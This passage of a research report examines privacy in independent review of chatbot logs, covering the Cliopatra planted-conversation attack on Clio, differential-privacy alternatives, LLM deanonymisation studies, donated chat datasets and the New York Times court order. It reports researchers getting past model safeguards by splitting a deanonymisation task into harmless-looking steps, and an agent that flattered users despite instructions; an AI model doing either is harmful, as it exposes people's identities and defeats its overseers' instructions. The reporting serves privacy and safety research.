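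Annamalai and colleagues accept that an attacker might need millions of conversations, but note that malicious users reportedly already operate on that scale, citing Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. They also argue that the threat model overlooks outside researchers and their acquaintances, who are best placed to attack because they know a study's questions in advance. Anthropic considers only the risk that malicious researchers might slip a harmful question into a study, and it relies on its review of the design to stop them. A researcher could instead propose an innocent question and plant conversations to exploit it.

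Anthropic has the better argument for the pilot, which was small, irregular and run with groups it trusted. Its argument would be weaker for safety reviews. Reviewers should ideally publish their questions beforehand, so nobody can pick the flattering results later, and repeat them on a schedule, so readers can see trends. Both practices would give attackers the information that Anthropic currently relies on them not having. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says the company hopes to expand the programme. Expansion would also increase the number of people who know what researchers are looking for.

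Planted conversations could distort a safety review even if they revealed no one's private information. A rival company could make a type of misuse look common by faking it. Anthropic mentions this risk but classifies it as a research integrity issue rather than a privacy issue.

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. The researchers doubt that filters will be enough without a formal guarantee. The privacy consultant who blogs as Ted thinks Clio may not need such a guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic doesn't share the data publicly, but that companies should at least explain why they do without one. Anthropic has now made the pilot's clusters public, so that reason no longer applies to those clusters.

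### What differential privacy guarantees

Formally, differential privacy is a property of a *mechanism*, a procedure that takes in data and produces an output with some randomness in it. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A mechanism *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

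Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Epsilon (ε) is often called the *privacy budget*. The EDPB's suggested test for inference similarly compares the output with and without one person's record.

Suppose the pharmacist's employer thinks there is a 1% chance that her conversation is in the data. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no release can raise that estimate above 2.7%. If ε is 5, the limit is 60%. If ε is 25, e^ε is about 72 billion and the limit is practically 100%, so the formula by itself guarantees almost no privacy.

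The guarantee holds for any set of other records, including planted ones. Whether an attacker adds 49 fake conversations to a cluster or 49,000, the limit on what he can learn about a real conversation in it stays the same.

### Urania

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe Google's attempt to build a system like Clio with this guarantee. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both Urania and Cliopatra, so the attack on Anthropic's method comes partly from someone with an alternative to offer. Urania works in five steps:

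1. A model summarises each conversation, and a second program turns the summary into an embedding, as in Clio.
2. A noisy version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters. It releases only the centres and never says which conversation belongs to which.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those whose noisy size is too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five words per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the words, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent words.
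5. A model writes the cluster's description from those words alone.

The last model never receives a conversation or a summary of one, so a planted instruction can't reach it. An attacker might still trick the model that picks the words, but each conversation can change at most five counts, each by one. Unlike Clio's protection, the guarantee therefore doesn't depend on any model following its instructions.

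Each step that reads the data uses some of the budget, and the amounts add up. If the clustering step can make a certain result up to e² times as likely, and the keyword step can make its own result up to e¹ times as likely, then the two results together can be up to e² × e¹ = e³ times as likely. Multiplying the factors therefore means adding the epsilons. The keyword step uses its budget only once across all the clusters, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster. Writing the descriptions uses none of the budget, because that step doesn't go back to the conversations.

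Liu and colleagues tested four settings on a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They measured topic coverage, the share of topics from a simplified, unprotected version of Clio that Urania also found. The totals below add the privacy budgets for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the word list.

| Setting | Total ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
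| No noise | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.907 |
| "Very low privacy" | 10 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 17 | 24 million times | 0.723 |
| "Low privacy" | 8 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 14 | 1.2 million times | 0.461 |
| "Medium privacy" | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 2,981 times | 0.271 |
| "High privacy" | 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 148 times | 0.078 |

Even the strictest of the four settings allows a factor of 148, and it loses more than 90% of topics. The number of clusters falls from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to about 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the clustering step, which places many centres so far from the data that they attract few or no conversations.

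The losses are also uneven. Between the two loosest settings, the number of clusters falls by 11% but topic coverage falls by 36%, so some kinds of conversation probably disappear entirely. Liu and colleagues can't tell which. A safety reviewer should assume that the rarer kinds, which include most serious misuse, disappear first.

Noise also makes the surviving descriptions vague. At the strictest setting, the noise on each keyword count has a standard deviation of about 7. With 200 words on the list, about two words that nobody used would reach a count of 20 or more by chance. An empty cluster can also pass the size check and receive random keywords. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

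Language models acting as judges nevertheless chose Urania's descriptions 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that the descriptions were good, because both systems averaged below 1.4 when a model scored each description separately from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the loss of detail more.

### Cliopatra against Urania

Liu and colleagues tested privacy with a weak attack. They tried to detect whether one sensitive conversation was in a dataset of 100, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.53 against Urania and only 0.58 against the unprotected system. That test alone would suggest that Clio's design needs little fixing. Cliopatra did far better because its attacker interferes with the data instead of just reading the output.

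Annamalai and colleagues ran Cliopatra against a simplified Urania, with these results:

| Models | Correct answers, ε = 25 | Correct answers, ε = 50 | Correct answers against Clio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 35% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% |

With Claude models and an epsilon of 25, about half the attacker's answers were wrong because the noise had put an unrelated disease into the description. He could no longer tell which answers to trust, an ability that had been his main advantage against Clio.

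The test favoured the attacker because the simplified version released every cluster regardless of size, and its word list included every disease the target might have, which a general list of 200 words wouldn't. The privacy budgets were also far looser than anyone should use for medical conversations. At an epsilon of 25, the formal guarantee provides almost no protection, so the table shows only how well the system resisted one attack, and a better attack might succeed. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large values mainly to compare Urania with Clio's automated check, and didn't test Urania at the stricter settings where it loses most of its topics.

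### One user with many conversations

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time. If the pharmacist discusses her medication in 30 conversations, the privacy budget for all of them together is 30 times as large, rising from 5 to 150. People who talk to a chatbot most about their troubles therefore get the least protection. Liu and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, solves this problem by giving up the search for unknown topics. The developer fixes a list of concepts before looking at the data. A program then gives each conversation a total weight of at most 1, which it can split between several concepts. If a user's weights add up to more than a set limit, the program scales them all down to fit. With a limit of 1, the pharmacist's 30 conversations count for no more than another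 user's single conversation. The system adds noise to the concept totals and publishes the largest ones, which a model turns into text. A checker rejects any sentence that the published totals don't support.

Fixed concepts also let a safety reviewer follow counts over time, because a concept such as "the reply advised stopping a medication" means the same thing every month, while Clio's clusters change from run to run. Razeghi tested the per-user version on Amazon and Yelp reviews, where it kept nearly all the weight of the ten largest concepts. Nobody seems to have tried it on chatbot conversations, which are longer and more varied.

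Rare concepts are a weakness of this method too. When Razeghi planted a few records about an extra concept, that concept seldom appeared in the list published by the version that protects single records. A reviewer could ask for the whole list instead of the top ten. In the simpler versions of the method, the system adds noise to every total before it picks the largest, so publishing all the noisy totals would use no more of the privacy budget.

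The choice of concepts would then determine whether a reviewer could detect misuse. Suppose 40 users each ask for help with a weapon once and about recipes 99 times. If both concepts are on the list, scaling each user's total contribution down to 1 leaves 0.01 for the weapon request. Together, the 40 users add 0.4 to the weapon total, which is too small to detect amid noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 (at an epsilon of 1). If the list contains only forms of misuse, the recipe requests aren't counted, so each user adds 1 and the total is 40. The reviewer could easily detect that, as long as the program that reads the conversations recognises the weapon requests.

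## Transcripts with identifying details removed

A reviewer can learn from a noisy total that about 300 replies advised someone to stop taking a medication. To find out whether the advice was dangerous, somebody has to read the replies. A developer can let an outsider do this by handing over de-identified transcripts, as a US court ordered OpenAI to do in the New York Times case. But removing the details that identify a user often removes the details that show what went wrong.

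### One message, five treatments

Suppose the Belgian pharmacist wrote this:

> Help me answer my sister Anke. I'm 43, I run the only pharmacy in Oudervelde, and I conduct the choir that sang for the king in June. I stopped my lithium three weeks ago and I can't sleep. Sign it Lies, lies@example.be.

The simplest method is *pattern matching*, in which a program removes strings with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged.

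*Name recognition* uses a model trained to spot people, places and organisations. It replaces Lies and Anke with PERSON and Oudervelde with LOCATION.

*Replacement codes* also remove identifying details, but they show which mentions refer to the same person. Anke becomes PERSON_2 wherever she appears, and the account gets one code for all its chats. A reader can then follow the story, but the text is only pseudonymised.

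After all three programs have processed the message, it still shows that its writer runs the only pharmacy in town and conducts a choir that sang for the king in June. A reader could find the choir's name in a newspaper report of the royal visit, then look up the conductor on the choir's website. The programs left these details in because they contain no names.

A language model can deal with this problem by *rewriting* the transcript. The model might produce "A health professional in her forties asks for help replying to a relative. She recently stopped a psychiatric medication and is sleeping badly." This version is much safer for Lies, but a doctor judging the chatbot's reply would want to know that the drug was lithium and that she stopped three weeks ago.

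The last treatment is to have a model write *synthetic conversations* that resemble the real ones, so that Lies might become a nurse in Ghent with a worried brother. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews and mixed some of them with real ones. Thirty people tried to tell them apart and were right 49.3% of the time. But Wen and Li had based the synthetic interviews on real people's lives, and the best AI models identified nearly half of those people. They keep the synthetic transcripts private to prevent misuse.

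Reviewers can't count real failures using synthetic conversations. If the model that wrote them made a dangerous answer look safer while imitating it, nobody outside the company would know.

### What the removal tools miss

The makers of WildChat, the public dataset on which the pilot's researchers practised, ran Presidio, Microsoft's tool for removing personal details, over its text. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) later checked a sample of that text with a second, commercial detector, which found personal details in over 70% of queries.

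That figure overstates how many people the collection exposes. Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and many of these came from stories and may be fictional. Hits in rarer categories, such as email and street addresses, were almost all correct, and many belonged to real people. The detector also correctly identified a passport number. About half of translation requests contained personal details, probably because people paste in whole letters and documents.

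Almost 15% of queries mentioned something sensitive that detectors of identifying details don't look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. A filter could therefore remove every name from a chat and still leave this sensitive information in.

### Language models as detectives

In August 2006, AOL published millions of its users' web searches with a number in place of each name. Reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Two years later, researchers published an attack that matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to named profiles on another site. These attacks needed either hours of human work or neat tables of data, so free text was fairly safe in practice.

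Language models have made it easier to identify people from redacted transcripts. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had a model go through the 125 interviews with scientists and pick out the 24 that discussed published work. A second model then searched the web for each publication and rated its own confidence.

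Li checked the matches with the top rating by hand and accepted six. A paper can have several authors, so a match doesn't always identify the speaker, but some of the six matches were to theses, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into steps that looked harmless.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran their own agent on 33 of the same interviews. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. Nobody has an answer key for these interviews, so both results depend on the researchers' judgement.

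To get an answer key, Lermen and colleagues used people who had made their identities public. They found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the names and links from the forum accounts and mixed these accounts into a pool of about 89,000. The attack had four steps:

1. A model summarised what each account revealed about its owner.
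2. A search on embeddings found the 100 accounts most similar to a given LinkedIn profile.
3. A second model picked the likeliest of the 100.
4. A stronger model compared the pair and gave a confidence score, and the attack made no guess if the score was too low.

The attack matched 45.1% of the profiles when the cutoff was set so that 99% of its guesses were right. A version of the Netflix attack adapted to the same data matched 0.1%. A larger pool of accounts gave people only limited protection. With a looser cutoff of 90%, the share matched fell from 68.3% among 1,000 accounts to 55.2% among 89,000. However, people who link their accounts publicly aren't trying to hide, so they are probably easier to find than most.

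Wen and Li returned to the Anthropic interviews and tried to identify the people in all 1,250. They verified 43 matches, or 3.4%, but couldn't tell how many they had missed, so they wrote the synthetic interviews, basing them on people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They removed every person's name and tested 15 configurations of AI models. The best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models with freely downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% without web search, using what they had learned in training. Confidence was also a good indicator of accuracy for six of the configurations that could search, with 89% to 97% of their confident answers correct.

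The gap between 3.4% and 48% is large. People who promote themselves on Reddit have websites and press coverage, while many of Anthropic's interviewees don't, and the 3.4% counts only matches that the researchers could verify. The risk for a pharmacist with a choir is probably somewhere in between. None of these experiments tried to identify people from a random sample of private chats with a commercial chatbot, so the rate for those chats is unknown, though Li cites a 2024 study that linked ChatGPT logs to published news articles that contained text from the logs.

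Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 of their interviews. They chose these from the ones that at least one model had already solved, so the percentages are useful for comparing defences but not for estimating the risk to an average person.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Identified by the average model | Identified by the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of names | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
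| Masking of named people, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| False details in place of true ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Cutting passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |

Masking is the standard treatment for public collections, but it gave the least protection. The model in the last row learned from records of earlier attacks which passages reveal someone's identity. It is the most promising of these methods for a safety reviewer because it leaves most of the text unchanged and adds no invented details. But it still fails more than half the time against the best attacker.

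False details protected people about as well on average, but several models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person. When models guess wrong, they often name an unrelated real person. A safety reviewer couldn't use such transcripts anyway, because a false dose or age can turn a good answer into a bad one.

A reviewer with ten thousand transcripts will probably have a model read them, which adds the risk that the model will identify someone. When Wen and Li told the models not to identify anyone, correct identifications fell to 21.6% on average. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name by searching, so reviewers should at least turn off web search.

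People in transcripts can become easier to identify over time. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, used web search to identify 42% of the people in the untreated interviews. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest setting. Li adds that scientists who described unfinished work may become identifiable once they publish it.

### When redaction removes the evidence

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to find out where somebody lives. If the name in the transcript has been replaced with PERSON, the target could be a senator, an ex-wife or a character in a novel, so the reviewer can't tell whether the chatbot helped a stalker or a novelist.

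Ages matter as much. A plan for eating 800 calories a day may be reasonable for a 50-year-old man under a doctor's care but is alarming for a 14-year-old girl, and the two chats look the same once the filter has removed the age. Places matter in conversations about suicide, where a user who names a bridge near home gives more cause for concern than one who names no place. Without the country, the reviewer can't check whether the chatbot gave a crisis line number the user could call.

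A developer can preserve some of the information that redaction would remove by replacing identifying details with categories, such as "former partner", "aged 13 to 15" or "bridge near the user's home". Each category narrows down who the user might be, so the reviewer should help to decide which ones are needed to answer the question under review. Knowing how many details of each kind the filter removed would also help the reviewer. Wen and Li recommend measuring both how useful a redacted transcript remains and how well it protects people, but they haven't yet done so for their own method.

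A record of which chats came from the same person is harder to keep safely. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, show what such a record can reveal. They studied an AI agent that guided people through four days of reflection on their careers, using every message from 185 participants over 687 sessions, along with survey answers. Although instructed not to flatter participants and to challenge them gently, the agent praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The participants it pressed most often to decide ended the study with the most doubts about their careers.

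A reviewer could have found the flattery in unconnected transcripts, but the finding about doubt required linking each person's sessions and survey answers. That finding is only a correlation, and people with more doubts may have hesitated more and so been pressed more. Still, a reviewer would need linked records like these to check whether a chatbot draws some users deeper into a delusion over several weeks. The spam operation that Anthropic found with Clio also became visible only when staff connected accounts.

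Public collections do a poor job of linking conversations by the same user. WildChat identifies users by a code computed from their internet address, so it may count someone who chats at home and then on a train as two people, or a whole university as one. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) discarded 3,099 codes that looked like shared networks, along with 677,000 conversations. That left 2.5 million conversations under 1.8 million codes, or about 1.4 per supposed user, which is far too few to show anyone's behaviour escalating.

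Better links also make users easier to identify. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users' posts in a large film forum with their posts in smaller ones. With 90% of guesses correct, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Thirty linked chats about a pharmacist's life would presumably make her much easier to identify than a single chat would. A developer could reduce this risk by using a new set of codes for every study, replacing dates with "day 1" and "day 9", and linking chats only for studies of change over time.

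Sometimes the person preparing the data removes whole conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford study from Anthropic's pilot, reports that Anthropic first removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. Anthropic describes a narrower removal, saying that it passed on most clusters describing misuse. Either way, the removal hardly affects a study of collaboration, but a study of misuse might lose most of the conversations it needs.

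Academics also filter the transcripts they study. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) uses WildChat to study how conversations go wrong, but excludes those tagged as adversarial or explicit before sampling.

### Public and donated conversations

Researchers who can't get a developer's records can collect conversations from users instead. These collections let outsiders read complete exchanges without asking the developer's permission.

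| Collection | How conversations got in | Size | Likely over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users got free access to GPT models and agreed to share their chats | About 3.2 million conversations, up to July 2025 | Heavy users and automated requests |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People tried out models on a research website | 1 million conversations | People testing models |
| ShareChat | Users made a link to a chat public, and researchers collected it | About 130,000 conversations, up to October 2025 | Chats worth showing to others |
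| sharetrawl | As ShareChat, with weekly updates | 244,484 conversations, up to September 2026 | Chats worth showing to others |
| Measure Protocol histories | Americans handed over their ChatGPT or Gemini history for payment | 2,626 people and over 1.1 million prompts | People willing to sell their history |

Hicke and Tomlinson measured the skew in WildChat by comparing it with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's heaviest ones. By the end of the periods they compared, requests to write text made up 55% of tasks in WildChat and 12% in Copilot. Huge numbers of later WildChat conversations came from programs that repeatedly sent the same template, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything after August 2024 from their main analysis.

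Microsoft has not published the Copilot conversations themselves. *Working with AI* (2025), an earlier study by the company's researchers, says that legal and privacy obligations prevent their release, even though a program had already removed personal details from them. That caution seems sensible given how little such removal achieves, but it means outsiders cannot check Microsoft's side of the comparison.

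The way transcripts are collected could make misuse look more or less common than it is. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that people may have used WildChat for sensitive or forbidden requests because it didn't require an OpenAI account. People who sell their chat history or post a link to a chat have a reason to leave such requests out. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns against treating any one collection as representative of AI use in general. Combining several collections doesn't cancel their biases unless someone knows how large each bias is.

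Developers are also unevenly represented. In the version of ShareChat that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined, 94,086 conversations came from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. An outsider checking Anthropic's claims with this dataset would have had very little data.

*sharetrawl* has more, with 7,936 Claude conversations. Its maintainer wants to study harm in real use, and complains that older collections lag behind current models and often cut out harmful output. A cheap model screened nearly the whole collection, and a stronger one scored the suspicious conversations and flagged 14,998, or 6.15%. Misinformation was by far the largest category, while 326 conversations concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

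The maintainer then checked the screen for misses, as a reviewer would want developers to do. The stronger model scored 2,000 conversations that the cheaper model had passed, and flagged one. That suggests about 76 misses in total, and at most 429, so the screen probably caught at least 97% of what the stronger model would have flagged. No person checked the stronger model's labels, so this doesn't show that they were right.

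The dataset's rates by platform can't show which company has better safeguards. The stronger model flagged 10.4% of conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and 4.1% of those with ChatGPT. But people share conversations that are funny or outrageous, and Grok's users may have different taste in what they post.

Donated histories are better for following people over time. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) describes the Measure Protocol collection, which includes timestamps and both sides of each conversation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants shared more personal information with ChatGPT, and more kinds of it, over time. Conversations in which they followed a suggestion from the model quadrupled over the period. Such trends are directly relevant to claims about emotional reliance. They also probably make recent histories harder to de-identify than old ones.

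The AI Observatory, led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, formerly of MIT, combines seven datasets that researchers had collected with users' consent. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that it covers 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Reuel complains that no independent source can corroborate AI companies' own usage reports.

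The Observatory can show how much a company's choice of method matters. Applying Anthropic's method to the Observatory's conversations excludes nearly half of them. A percentage calculated from the rest could be accurate and still mislead a reader who took it to describe everything people do with AI.

The collection is much too small to test claims about rare misuse. Even if all 24,521 conversations were a random sample of one company's traffic and contained no serious violations, they would only rule out rates above about 1 in 8,000. The hypothetical month used earlier had one serious violation in 200,000 conversations, a much lower rate. The collection also covers 52 models, with an average of fewer than 500 conversations per model.

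Transcript collections gathered outside AI companies are better at showing that something happens than how often it happens. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that two companies' recent usage reports don't mention erotic or pornographic content, while WildChat contains plenty. A developer shown a bad transcript could reply that the model has since changed, and would often be right if the collection is months old.

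### What the users agreed to

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access. Their agreement doesn't cover the other people in the private emails, text messages and letter of recommendation that users pasted in.

Creating a public link is an even weaker form of consent. ShareChat and sharetrawl contain chats that users made public, but some users may have meant to show a chat to only one friend. Cox (2026) reports in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* that Google's search results in July 2026 included many Claude chats whose authors may not have known that strangers could find them. A year earlier, Obsidian Security's *143,000 Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT Chats Publicly Accessible* (2025) described a similar discovery on Archive.org, a site that preserves web pages. Reviewers who use these chats because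 they are already public add to the number of people who read them.

The scientists in Anthropic's interviews had given firmer consent. When Li reported the re-identifications and asked Anthropic to take the data down, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Li plausibly argues that some would have taken this as a promise of anonymity. As of early January 2026, Anthropic had clarified the dataset's description but done nothing more.

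For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses or share participants' data with outside researchers and journalists, subject to the choices participants make during the session. This makes it clearer who might read the answers. Anthropic doesn't tell participants how likely a reader is to identify them, and on the evidence so far nobody could estimate that reliably.

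Withdrawing consent is difficult after publication. Turning off ChatGPT's setting for model improvement doesn't remove earlier chats already eligible for use, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). The maintainer of sharetrawl deletes a conversation from the next weekly release if someone in it asks, and requires everyone who downloaded the conversation to delete their copies when notified. But the person has to know that the collection exists and find the chat in it, and the maintainer has to trust those who downloaded it to comply.

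## The court order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI gave 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the lawyers of companies that were suing it, and nobody asked the users for consent first. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on Times articles without permission, and other news publishers later sued too. They also alleged that ChatGPT reproduced their articles for its users. OpenAI called this "a rare bug" in a January 2024 blog post, which the publishers quote in News Plaintiffs (2026), their motion to have OpenAI punished for withholding evidence. A court helped the publishers test OpenAI's claim about how its released model behaves.

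The Times's own experiments couldn't settle whether ChatGPT reproduces its articles in ordinary use. The newspaper had got ChatGPT to reproduce them, but OpenAI accused it of manipulating the prompts. OpenAI (2025) points out in a brief that the Times's lawyer had conceded that the examples weren't meant to show how an average person uses the model. Average use matters legally because OpenAI's main defence is *fair use*, a US rule that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether it harms the market for the original. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026), who sides with OpenAI on training, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that courts should look at outputs "under realistic conditions". The chat logs are the best record of those conditions.

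### The deleted chats

The first dispute was about conversations that OpenAI was erasing because users had deleted them or marked them temporary. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence issues in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep everything it would otherwise delete. Three days later, in her *Order* (2025), Wang repeated a hypothetical from an earlier hearing in which a user finds a way round the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If people do that, the surviving chats are a biased sample.

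OpenAI made its fullest privacy argument in reply, saying that people use ChatGPT to write wedding vows, household budgets and business plans, and that deleting a chat is their clearest way of showing it should stay private. It compared the order to forbidding Gmail users to delete emails because a few might contain a copied article. The publishers estimated that only 0.006% of conversations might be relevant, and they hadn't found any outside user who had read paywalled articles through ChatGPT. One business customer tried to join the case to protect its trade secrets. The software developer Simon Willison called the order "very worrying" in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

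OpenAI also proposed an experiment comparing two random samples, one from the chats it normally keeps and another from those chats plus the ones it would normally have erased. If copied articles were more common in the second sample, the deletions had skewed the evidence. The publishers rejected the offer, but a similar experiment would be useful to safety reviewers, because nobody outside the companies knows whether people who misuse a model delete more of their chats. Sampling the deleted chats separately would work better, because mixing them with the others dilutes any difference.

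District Judge Sidney Stein kept the preservation order in force in June 2025, according to Law360. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has since restored users' control over their chats.

### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. In July the publishers asked the court for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the engineering cost and offered 20 million with personal details removed. The publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

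A sample of 20 million conversations was enough for the main question. If 0.006% of conversations are relevant, the sample should contain about 1,200 of them, and that number would rarely vary by more than 6% by chance. A sample of 120 million would cut the margin to a little over 2%. The larger sample would mostly have helped to detect rarer things, such as word-for-word copying from one small newspaper.

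In October OpenAI changed its position and wanted to search the 20 million conversations itself, handing over only those that matched the publishers' works. The publishers went back to court the next day. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and on 2 December she refused to reconsider. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026.

### Who runs the search

OpenAI's October proposal would have protected privacy much better. If the publishers' estimate was right, their lawyers would have received about 1,200 of the 20 million conversations.

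The judges preferred the whole sample partly because chats without any copied text still bear on fair use. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that a broad range of outputs could show whether ChatGPT competes with news sites even when it doesn't copy them. Stein added that such chats might help OpenAI's defence, since many conversations without copying would suggest that copying is rare.

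The other was Wang's view that a complete analysis needed the whole sample. A count of 1,200 copied articles could mean that copying is common or very rare, depending on how many conversations the search covered. OpenAI could have told the publishers that it had searched 20 million conversations, but they couldn't have checked what the search missed. A search for exact sentences, for example, would miss an article in which ChatGPT changed every tenth word. The legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider observes that when one side controls the tools and the matching rules, the other can't confirm that the results are complete or try a different theory. A safety reviewer who receives only flagged conversations can't do either of these things.

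The judges relied on three privacy safeguards. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of chats OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a *protective order* already limited who could see evidence in the case and what they could do with it. According to News Plaintiffs (2025), a letter from the publishers to Wang, if OpenAI marked the chats confidential or for attorneys' eyes only, a small group bound by strict rules could read them. OpenAI also set up access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that weren't directly relevant.

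The first safeguard, taking a smaller sample, protects only the people left out of it. The second, de-identification, is doubtful given how often language models can identify people from redacted text. The National Law Review article questions whether even de-identification and a protective order together are enough, because that depends on what a user typed. So most of the protection came from the protective order, which works because a judge can punish lawyers who break it.

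OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein found the comparison poor because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications". That is a real difference, but those users did not volunteer to share their conversations with a newspaper's lawyers. Stein also held that no law required Wang to choose the least burdensome method. In a November letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI warned of a "dangerous precedent", under which anyone who sues an AI company could demand tens of millions of conversations without first narrowing them down.

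The publishers called the privacy objection a pretext, and they had some evidence. OpenAI had offered the 20 million conversations and then de-identified all of them. Wang wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or never meant to hand them over, and that "neither bode well". OpenAI's lawyers had also told her that the most relevant precedent was a music publishers' case against Anthropic, where the sample was five million chats, but they later argued that the case didn't apply. Still, OpenAI's objection could be sound even if its motives were selfish, because the users' interest in privacy was the same either way.

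### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang put at over a thousand per conversation. OpenAI described them as "intentionally robust". Wang called the data "unusable", according to the hearing transcript that the News Plaintiffs quote. A version with fewer redactions arrived on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers complain that it still hides some of their names and web domains, which are the most obvious search terms.

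The sample had other gaps. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports which customers it left out, and the publishers describe the remaining gaps in their motion.

| Missing from the sample | Why | Likely effect on a count of copied articles |
|---|---|---|
| Business, education and API conversations | Never part of it | The count doesn't cover these customers |
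| Chats that users deleted or marked temporary before the preservation order | OpenAI had erased them | Too low, if people who copied articles deleted more |
| About 10% of the conversations first selected | OpenAI deleted some and lost others to a "processing error", then substituted new ones | Too low, if the substitutes include fewer chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, as the publishers say |
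| Some publishers' names and domains | Redaction | Too low, because searches miss them |

The publishers say OpenAI deleted more than a million of the selected conversations while Wang's preservation order was in force. Wang said in February 2026 that it was still an open question whether OpenAI had complied.

OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which summarises a brief that OpenAI filed on 23 October. That is about one in 830,000, though allowing for chance, the rate is probably between one in 1.3 million and one in 560,000. The figure comes from a party to the case, but it supports calling word-for-word copying in consumer chats "rare". OpenAI held more than 60 billion conversation records in May 2025, and the same rate across all of them would still give about 72,000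 verbatim outputs.

The substituted conversations probably don't change the result much. Even if the missing two million copied articles ten times as often as the rest, the original sample would have contained about 46 verbatim outputs rather than 24. Missed matches are harder to allow for, because nobody can count them without repeating the search with different rules. The count also excludes close paraphrases and summaries, which could compete with the original articles too. OpenAI's full brief is under seal, so readers can't fully check how its expert searched.

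### Another 88 million

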